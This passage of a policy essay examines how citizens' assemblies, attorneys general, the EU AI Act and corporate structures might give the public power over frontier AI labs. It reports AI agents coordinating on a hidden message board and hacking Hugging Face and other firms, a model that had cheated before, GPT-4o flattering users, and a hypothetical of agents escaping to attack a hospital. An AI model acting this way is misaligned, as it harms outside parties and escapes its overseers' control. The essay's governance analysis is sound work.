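2. People discuss the draft with each other online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They can replace its recommendations and add their own reasons.
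3. Governments hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the UN would convene, can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

In an earlier version of this plan, the UN would start the process. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that it commission a global assembly to draw up a bill of rights for AI, while local assemblies wrote policies to suit their own countries. Former assembly members would help run the process. Starting with companies makes the new plan faster but less independent.

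Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity. Even if all of ChatGPT's billion monthly users answered, about seven people in eight would be left out. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. But that took a very long time, and her plan is meant for a world that may have only a few years. If time ran out after the first tier, the remaining text would be the one least representative of humanity.

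AI summaries could also distort what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to understate moral differences between cultures. If one person writes that AI must follow her religion's teaching and another writes that it must keep out of religion, a summary that "AI should respect people's beliefs" would make them appear to agree and omit what each asked for.

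Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, so that outsiders could see which positions the models took and abandoned. That would be better than a single unexplained text. But a few labs would still control all the models, and the models might share the same blind spots, so she relies on the human discussions in the later tiers to correct them.

### What AI can do in a discussion

Taiwan's 2024 assembly on online fraud gave AI a modest role. Tang recalls that at each online table of ten, the system displayed a transcript, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. An idea went beyond the table only if everyone there could live with it, which kept the most drastic proposals from advancing.

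If the question were the pace of AI, that rule might eliminate both a complete halt and an all-out race at the first table, before anyone else had heard the arguments for them.

In South Korea, a university team used AI to connect an assembly with people outside it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes how 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district discussed climate policy while other citizens sent in opinions online. AI helped these citizens clarify their submissions, identified views that many of them shared, and summarised the comments for the assembly. This goes a little way towards answering Lafont's objection that outsiders have no part in a panel's reasoning, because they could send it arguments.

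Habermolt, a debate system built in Singapore, delegates much more to AI. It creates an agent that learns a user's views and argues for them online, and the user can read and correct what the agent wrote. This saves time, but a user who doesn't follow the debate may miss an argument that would have changed her mind. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise AI simulations that replace real participation.

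Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents AI summaries as a way to overcome the limits of panels with only tens or hundreds of members. But a large group isn't necessarily representative, as GM Nation's open meetings showed. The better argument for AI facilitators is that they could make very large discussions practical. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups, but a million people at tables of ten would need 100,000 facilitators, more than any organiser could easily train.

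These examples are fairly good evidence that AI can keep a large discussion in order, but much weaker evidence that it helps people reach better judgements. An organiser could test this by giving half the tables a human facilitator and the other half an AI one, then comparing what members learned and how their views changed.

### A witness that rivals can trust

Landemore's second proposal, written with Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, concerns the pace of AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) describes a race among American labs inside a race between the United States and China. Labs and officials use the competition with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

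Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them for days, only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. All the hunters would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith that the others will stay.

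Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pace, meaning to slow down together, or to race. With some invented numbers, the first lab's payoffs might be:

| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| The first lab paces | 4 | 0 |
| The first lab races | 3 | 2 |

Pacing gives the first lab 4 if the other lab also paces and nothing if the other lab races, while racing gives it 3 or 2 in those same cases. Let *p* be the probability that the other lab paces. The first lab's expected value is 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds.

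Pacing together is harder with more rivals, because a single defector can make it fail. Suppose one of five labs thinks each of its four rivals has a 90% chance of pacing. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four pace is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just below the two-thirds threshold for pacing, so the lab would race even though it trusts each rival quite a lot.

Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need assurance more than coercion by a world government. Assurance has two parts, verification and a witness every side believes. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit would provide some verification. But the labs engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which is unlikely to satisfy a competitor, let alone the Chinese government.

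### Is the AI race really a stag hunt?

The argument fails if a lone racer gains too much. If that payoff is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than 4*p* because *p* can't exceed 1. A lab would then race even if it were certain that its rival would pace, so more trust wouldn't help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each by pacing.

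*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses nuclear weapons to show how close a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt can be. Suppose building a bomb uses up 1 unit of a country's resources, and a country can take 2 units from its rival if only it has a bomb. A country that builds alone gains 1, and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each country is therefore better off building whatever the other does, which makes the decision to build a prisoner's dilemma. Launching the bombs is more like a stag hunt, because each country would rather hold back as long as the other does.

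Whether AI labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 5 if all goes well and −5 if the winner loses control of its model. With a 20% chance of losing control, the expected value of winning alone is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or 3, and with the other payoffs unchanged the race is a stag hunt. With a 5% chance, the expected value is 4.5 and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who disagree only about the risk could therefore disagree about whether pacing can ever make sense.

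Some people inside the labs think the risk is high. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tang (2026) in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*. Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins implies a bigger prize, a smaller danger, or both. If one side believes that racing is always the better choice, the other can't safely slow down either, however worried it is. The stag hunt therefore seems to fit what several lab leaders say they want, but it is less clear that it fits the contest between governments.

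### Would an assembly change what rivals believe?

A lab needs to know whether its rival is secretly training a stronger model, and an inspector with access to the rival's computers is much better able to find out than an assembly of lay people. The assembly's assurance seems unlikely to add anything if both labs already trust the inspectors, and if they don't, the assembly has no better evidence to offer.

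An assembly could be more useful before the inspectors start work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability, in one country or worldwide. Somebody has to choose the level and the timetable, and the choice depends on how much risk people will accept for benefits such as earlier cures. A Chinese official would have less reason to suspect a threshold from a global assembly than one from Anthropic.

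Public participation might also discourage cheating. A government that broke a limit agreed by people from every region, including its own citizens, could lose more goodwill than one that broke a deal between companies. In the example, this would lower the lone racer's payoff from 5, perhaps to less than 4. But governments tolerate a lot of disapproval when they think their security is at stake.

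The assembly's independence would also be hard to establish. Under the 2023 plan, it would be convened by the UN, whose members are governments. Americans might doubt that Chinese members felt free to criticise Beijing, and Chinese officials might suspect that American labs had supplied most of the experts. Both sides would have to accept the selection method and the witnesses before the assembly met, which would be a small test of whether they can cooperate.

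### A council that chooses model constitutions

The American legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes something smaller that one government could set up alone. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, describes a People's AI Constitution Council, which would work as follows:

1. A representative group of 100 Americans, selected at random, spends three months learning about AI. Experts from government and industry compile the material, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) probably vets it.
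2. Labs, research organisations and universities submit constitutions for AI models. Members of the public can submit one too if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
3. CAISI tests how models trained on each constitution behave and reports any serious risks or gaps.
4. The council picks three constitutions. It doesn't write its own.
5. For two years, the government makes adopting one of the three a condition of federal contracts. CAISI can recall the council to consider amendments if AI changes too much in the meantime.
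6. A new council then keeps, amends or replaces them.

Participation would be voluntary, but a lab that refused would lose government business. Frazier expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. This gives labs a stronger incentive to take part than anything in their own consultations.

Labs would still have a lot of influence over the outcome. They could write many of the candidates, and each lab could then adopt the winner closest to its existing rules. A lab could also train one model for the government and sell a different one to everyone else, since Frazier would allow models trained to other standards.

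The signature requirement is a weak safeguard. David Altman writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. A lab that showed a petition to 100 million users would need only one in a thousand to sign.

The council would also be limited to helping decide how models behave, which is part of the question of what AI is for. It would have no say in whether or when a lab trains a more powerful model. A government could in principle use the same pressure to influence the pace of development, by buying only from labs that kept to an agreed waiting period between models.

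### What to leave to the experts

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 August, Xiyue (2026) argues that an assembly should decide what society values and how much risk it will accept. It should also set the limits of emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to experts, because it takes speed and specialised knowledge, and the details might help somebody cause harm.

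For example, an assembly might decide in March that officials may disconnect a dangerous model from the internet for three days without a court order, but must publish their reasons within a week. If AI agents running on such a model broke into another company's servers in September, engineers would work out how it happened and officials would disconnect the model. The following spring, an assembly would check whether the disconnection had lasted longer than three days and, if so, why.

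Setting the limits beforehand has a clear advantage over leaving the police to define an emergency, as Detroit's surveillance ordinance did. Tang would also have governments bind themselves against popular demands. In SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026), a record of a talk in Tokyo, Tang gives the example of a government that promises never to censor everything online, even if a popular vote calls for it. The model is Odysseus, who had sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens.

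Diagnosis and values overlap more than Xiyue suggests. An engineer who reports that a model's behaviour was "within acceptable limits" has judged what is acceptable. The reviewing assembly would need to question the engineers, much as the Danish panels questioned economists. It would also need to learn of the incidents. Tang notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, the report disclosed that the model had cheated before, but this came to light only because an outsider was harmed.

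### If rivals will not wait

A country that stops to consult its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. This objection matters most when citizens decide to slow development. It applies least to Frazier's council, which would select constitutions while labs kept training, and to Xiyue's emergency limits, which an assembly would set before anyone needed them. Landemore's consultation could also run alongside development.

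Tang accepts that a lab that stops alone lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and so wants shared rules instead of voluntary pledges. Tang's example is the Montreal Protocol, the international treaty that addressed the hole in the ozone layer. Once the treaty set a date for ending the old refrigerants, investors pressed managers to switch, and manufacturers did. But those manufacturers could still sell fridges with a different refrigerant, whereas a lab has no equally good substitute for a more capable model. A secret training run may also be harder to detect than a banned chemical on sale.

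A slowdown could also be selective. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, proposes letting safe uses such as translation accelerate and moving computing power to them from the least understood systems. A country would then give up less by slowing down, though it might still give up the systems its military values most.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that distrust of China is a reason to test its intentions. In September it urged the United States to raise the pace of AI development in talks with China, though it expected no treaty from them. The United States would give up very little by talking, and it would learn something if China refused. This is a good reply to people who won't discuss a joint slowdown, but it doesn't justify slowing down before China agrees to do the same. The case for slowing down first depends on the danger being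 so great that even the winner would regret the race.

### If companies run the process, or nobody obeys

Landemore's first tier is the most exposed to company control, since labs would ask the questions, collect the answers and summarise them. Tang argues that subscriptions give a chatbot's owner an incentive to flatter users, and that advertising rewards whatever divides people. A consultation through the same chatbots could have both problems. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies don't own the process, but people might have been arguing over the companies' draft for years before the UN convened its assembly. An outside body could write the questions and publish the original answers, with names removed, so that others could check the summary.

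Landemore's constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it and governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. Landemore concedes that countries break the declaration every day, but adds that those refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. This threat might worry Europe, which depends on other countries for chips, but it is weak against the United States, home to Nvidia and most of the leading labs.

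The global witness could not compel anyone either, and Xiyue's limits would bind officials only if a legislature made them law. Only the decision of Frazier's council would have a direct commercial consequence, provided the government kept the rule even when it disliked the result.

The labs could bind themselves sooner. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that such choices should go through democratic processes. OpenAI could act on this by promising, before an assembly meets, to follow its recommendation about the next model or explain publicly why not. Tang calls such a promise an "engagement contract" and thinks organisers owe one to anyone whose time they take.

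An assembly disbands after it reports, however, so others have to check whether the promise is kept. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and argues for studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unions, parties and local campaigns can keep asking about a recommendation two years later. The residents' group in Port Washington won a binding rule by collecting signatures, without a randomly selected panel.

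## What institutions would need in order to give the public power over AI companies

A petition like Port Washington's cannot bind an AI company. To direct one, the public would need legal authority over it, information about what it is doing, technical staff who don't work for it, a secretariat that can run a citizens' panel, someone with a duty to respond, and jurisdiction broad enough that the company can't escape by moving. Parts of most of these exist as of December 2026, but few were designed with citizens in mind.

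### A legal hold on private firms

Without legal power over the company, a panel can only give it advice. Opponents of a nuclear reactor could contest two licences, but an American AI lab needs no federal licence to train or release a model. Bills that might change this are still pending. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, lets each lab write its own safety plan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Penalties could reach millions of dollars (Fortune, 2026), which is not much for a frontier lab.

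The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). The first test of these powers came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open that month.

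Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some think an exemption for research excludes the labs' internal testing. If they are right, Europe can control what labs sell there but has much less control over how they build it. The unreleased models that labs use to build newer models would be largely outside its control.

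### What two attorneys general got from OpenAI

OpenAI's origins gave two American states a different kind of power over it. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

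OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company can pursue a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed in October 2025 not to object, on conditions. The most important, from Delaware's statement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are these:

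- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of the state. It also pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change.
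- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year.

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Later evidence counts partly against him. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in a 2026 trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. But Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by a coalition that monitors the restructuring, found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's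 board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who isn't on the company's board.

California sued both the Foundation and the company in November over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Delaware has also opened an investigation, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

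The states' conditions give the public more control over a frontier lab than any of the labs' own consultations did, but they depend on OpenAI having started as a charity, unlike Google and Meta. Voters elect both states' attorneys general, so the public has some connection to the process, but the conditions give ordinary people no part in the safety committee's decisions.

### Finding out what the labs are doing

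A panel can't deliberate about something it doesn't know about, and sometimes the lab doesn't know either. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 2026, and about 700 of them took part in the July attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

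SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, and protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. These rules help officials more than the public. Outside evaluators could partly make up for this, but in the United States their access to a lab depends on its invitation. A panel would need the right to see their findings and the incident reports, including any parts that embarrass the company.

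Users can also supply information. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and people complained online that it flattered them, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. The company reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that social media catches only faults that make popular posts. They propose a permanent system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a problem. The administrator groups similar reports, looks for patterns, and acts once a pattern meets a condition. The American system for reporting side effects of vaccines works like this. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public version for AI in mainstream use.

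Reports from the public could have given a panel early warning about the flattery, but they would have helped little with the Hugging Face attack, because the public was not using the models involved.

### Secret and dangerous information

Officials can't publish some of what a panel might want to know, such as how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts handle the technical work and matters "beyond public view", such as national security. This makes sense for instructions for making a pathogen, but it would be a poor rule for decisions about how fast to develop AI, because the government already treats winning the AI race as a matter of national security and could use that label to keep the whole subject away from citizens.

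Giving all 100 members of a panel the secret material would be risky. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten people it is about 10%. So the panel could choose ten members by lot for security vetting. They would read the secret material and tell the other 90 whether the public briefing was a fair summary. Vetting would exclude some people, which would make the ten less representative. The other 90 would also have to trust them, but they would be trusting fellow members on a fairly narrow point.

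American courts offer another model. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace secret evidence with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. A judge could also check the briefing given to a citizens' panel on AI, and send it back if it left out something that might change members' minds. Neither arrangement yet exists for such a panel.

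### Technical staff and a secretariat

Lay people can decide how much risk to accept, but they need someone to tell them whether a lab's risk estimate is believable. If only the lab's own engineers can do that, the lab has a lot of control over the answer. The US government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Both employ people who can test advanced models, and both began doing so under voluntary agreements with the companies. They work for governments, so a public panel could request a particular test but could not require it.

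These engineers also need to be paid, but whoever pays them should not choose them. California's arrangement for reviewing changes at OpenAI does this well, because the attorney general picks the experts and the nonprofit pays them. But it covers changes such as a sale of the company, not the safety of new models. Extending it to model safety would be more useful than the White House's plan, under which each company chooses its own auditors.

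Running the panel is the easiest part. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites a count of 733 broadly similar panels and assemblies by October 2023, so organisers have plenty of experience. The Danish Board of Technology managed with about a dozen staff, and South Korea's reactor poll took about three months, partly because organisers had to recruit everyone from scratch. A standing panel would save most of that time and could complete its security vetting in advance. However, frontier AI has no permanent secretariat to run one.

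### A duty to respond, and reach across borders

Without a duty to respond, a government can thank a panel and do nothing, which is close to what Snohomish County's council had done by the autumn. Many people want a stronger rule. In a 2021 survey that DemocracyNext cites, between 55% and 71% of people in France, Germany, Italy and the UK thought governments should have to implement assemblies' recommendations.

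The closest any frontier lab comes to a duty to answer citizens' recommendations is OpenAI's obligation to meet California's attorney general and publish a yearly report. Its first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain when the safety committee had delayed a model and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI could meet the reporting requirement without answering these questions, and a recommendation from citizens doesn't oblige it to publish a report.

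To enforce a law, a government also needs leverage over companies within its own territory. Europe can threaten a lab with the loss of a large market. OpenAI is headquartered in California, which would get 21 days' warning if the company decided to leave. Neither government has much power over a Chinese lab that sells nothing in its territory, or over a model that an American lab uses only internally. Europe would need another government's cooperation in those cases.

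### Anthropic's trust and its shares without votes

Anthropic's founders gave an outside body some control over the company's board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five members who have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement setting the trust's rules is not public, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

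When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it created a separate share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Its seven founders own that share through a company. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

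The public doesn't choose the trustees, can't remove them, and can't read their rules, though the trustees may well be wiser about AI than investors would be.

Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, or 846.8 million, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, reported in the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the fund might make large donations or direct payments to groups such as workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic owns the fund and had not said who would oversee it when EconoTimes published *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

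The fund's shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. The public may therefore get some of the proceeds, but only after other people have decided what to build and how fast. Comsat's public directors did have votes on the company's decisions, but too few to win.

A share of the proceeds can even give the public a reason to want less caution. If a slowdown cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the fund would lose $7 billion that it could have spent on displaced workers. The OpenAI Foundation does have a say, but it faces a similar conflict, because its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion and a 10% fall would cost it about $20 billion. Its directors must ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions, but they would find it hard to ignore how a delay would affect their own charity's budget.

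### A hypothetical case: 100 people and a slowdown

In this hypothetical, Congress passes a law in 2027 creating a standing panel of 100 Americans chosen by lot, which must decide what conditions should trigger a slowdown. The first two columns below are invented, and the last describes December 2026.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Where it would break today |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | A lab reports that AI now leads most of its research. Under the law, this report triggers a question to the panel | No federal law contains such a trigger |
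| 18 January | Government engineers confirm the report inside the lab | American labs admit outside evaluators by choice |
| 12 February to 12 March | The panel meets for three weekends, and ten vetted members check its briefing against secret material | There is no panel, secretariat or vetting procedure |
| 12 March | By 74 votes to 26, the panel adopts a condition: if a lab's agents escape and attack an outside system, the lab must stop training larger models for 60 days | The vote would be advice |
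| 11 April | The regulator's deadline to make the condition binding or publish its reasons for refusing. It makes it binding | Nobody has a duty to respond |
| 5 June | A lab reports that its agents have attacked a hospital's computers | The lab might not notice for a week |
| 7 June | The lab stops, and inspectors check its computers until 6 August | No federal agency has clear power to order this |

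The panel itself would be cheap, at about $500,000 a year. Paying 100 members $250 a day for six days, spread over three weekends, would cost $150,000. Travel, hotels and childcare at $600 per person per weekend would add $180,000, and facilitators, rooms and recruitment might add another $170,000. Staff would cost more, with $1.8 million a year for a secretariat of twelve at $150,000 each and $4 million for ten engineers at $400,000 each. The total would be $6.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of it for the engineers.

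The delay costs the lab far more. Suppose the lab has $60 billion in annual revenue and its next model would raise that by 10%, or $6 billion a year. A 60-day delay would cost it about $1 billion in sales ($6 billion × 60 ÷ 365). If the law copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue, disobeying could cost $1.8 billion, so obeying would be cheaper. But if the model would raise revenue by 30%, the delay would cost about $3 billion, and the lab would lose less by paying the fine.

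The break-even point is a revenue rise of about 18%, whatever the lab's size. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, so a single fine of 3% might not be enough. The regulator would need the power to fine the lab again for each further week, or to stop it from selling the model, as Europe can.

Today the process would stop at the first row because nothing requires anyone to ask the panel. OpenAI could run a smaller version without a new law. Its safety committee could ask a panel which conditions should trigger a halt, promise to adopt them or explain why not, and halt releases when one was met. But the committee's clearest power is over releases, so training might continue, and it has no power over OpenAI's rivals.

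### Capture and delay

A lab that stands to lose $1 billion has a strong reason to influence the panel. If it spent 1% of that on persuasion, it would outspend the panel's annual budget. Choosing members by lot stops the lab from picking sympathetic members, but a standing panel gives lobbyists time to find out who the members are. Replacing half the members each year and publishing every contact with a company would help. The engineers may be easier to influence, because a lab can offer them a better-paid job afterwards. Requiring them to wait before taking such a job would reduce that temptation but make them harder to recruit.

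Delay is a good reason not to ask citizens to respond to an emergency, but a weaker reason not to have them set rules in advance. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint, and the imaginary panel needed three months to reach a binding rule. But the rule was ready before the June attack, and the lab stopped two days after reporting it. The panel also didn't slow the labs, which kept working at full speed while it met. Delay would be a stronger objection if the law made labs wait for the panel's answer.

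However, a rule written in March might not fit what happens in June. If the agents had only borrowed the hospital's computing power to finish a task, the lab's lawyers would say this was not an attack. The regulator would then have to decide what the panel had meant, which would give officials back some of the discretion the panel was supposed to take from them. The law could let the regulator order a short pause and send doubtful cases back to the panel, which would take another weekend and cost about $170,000.
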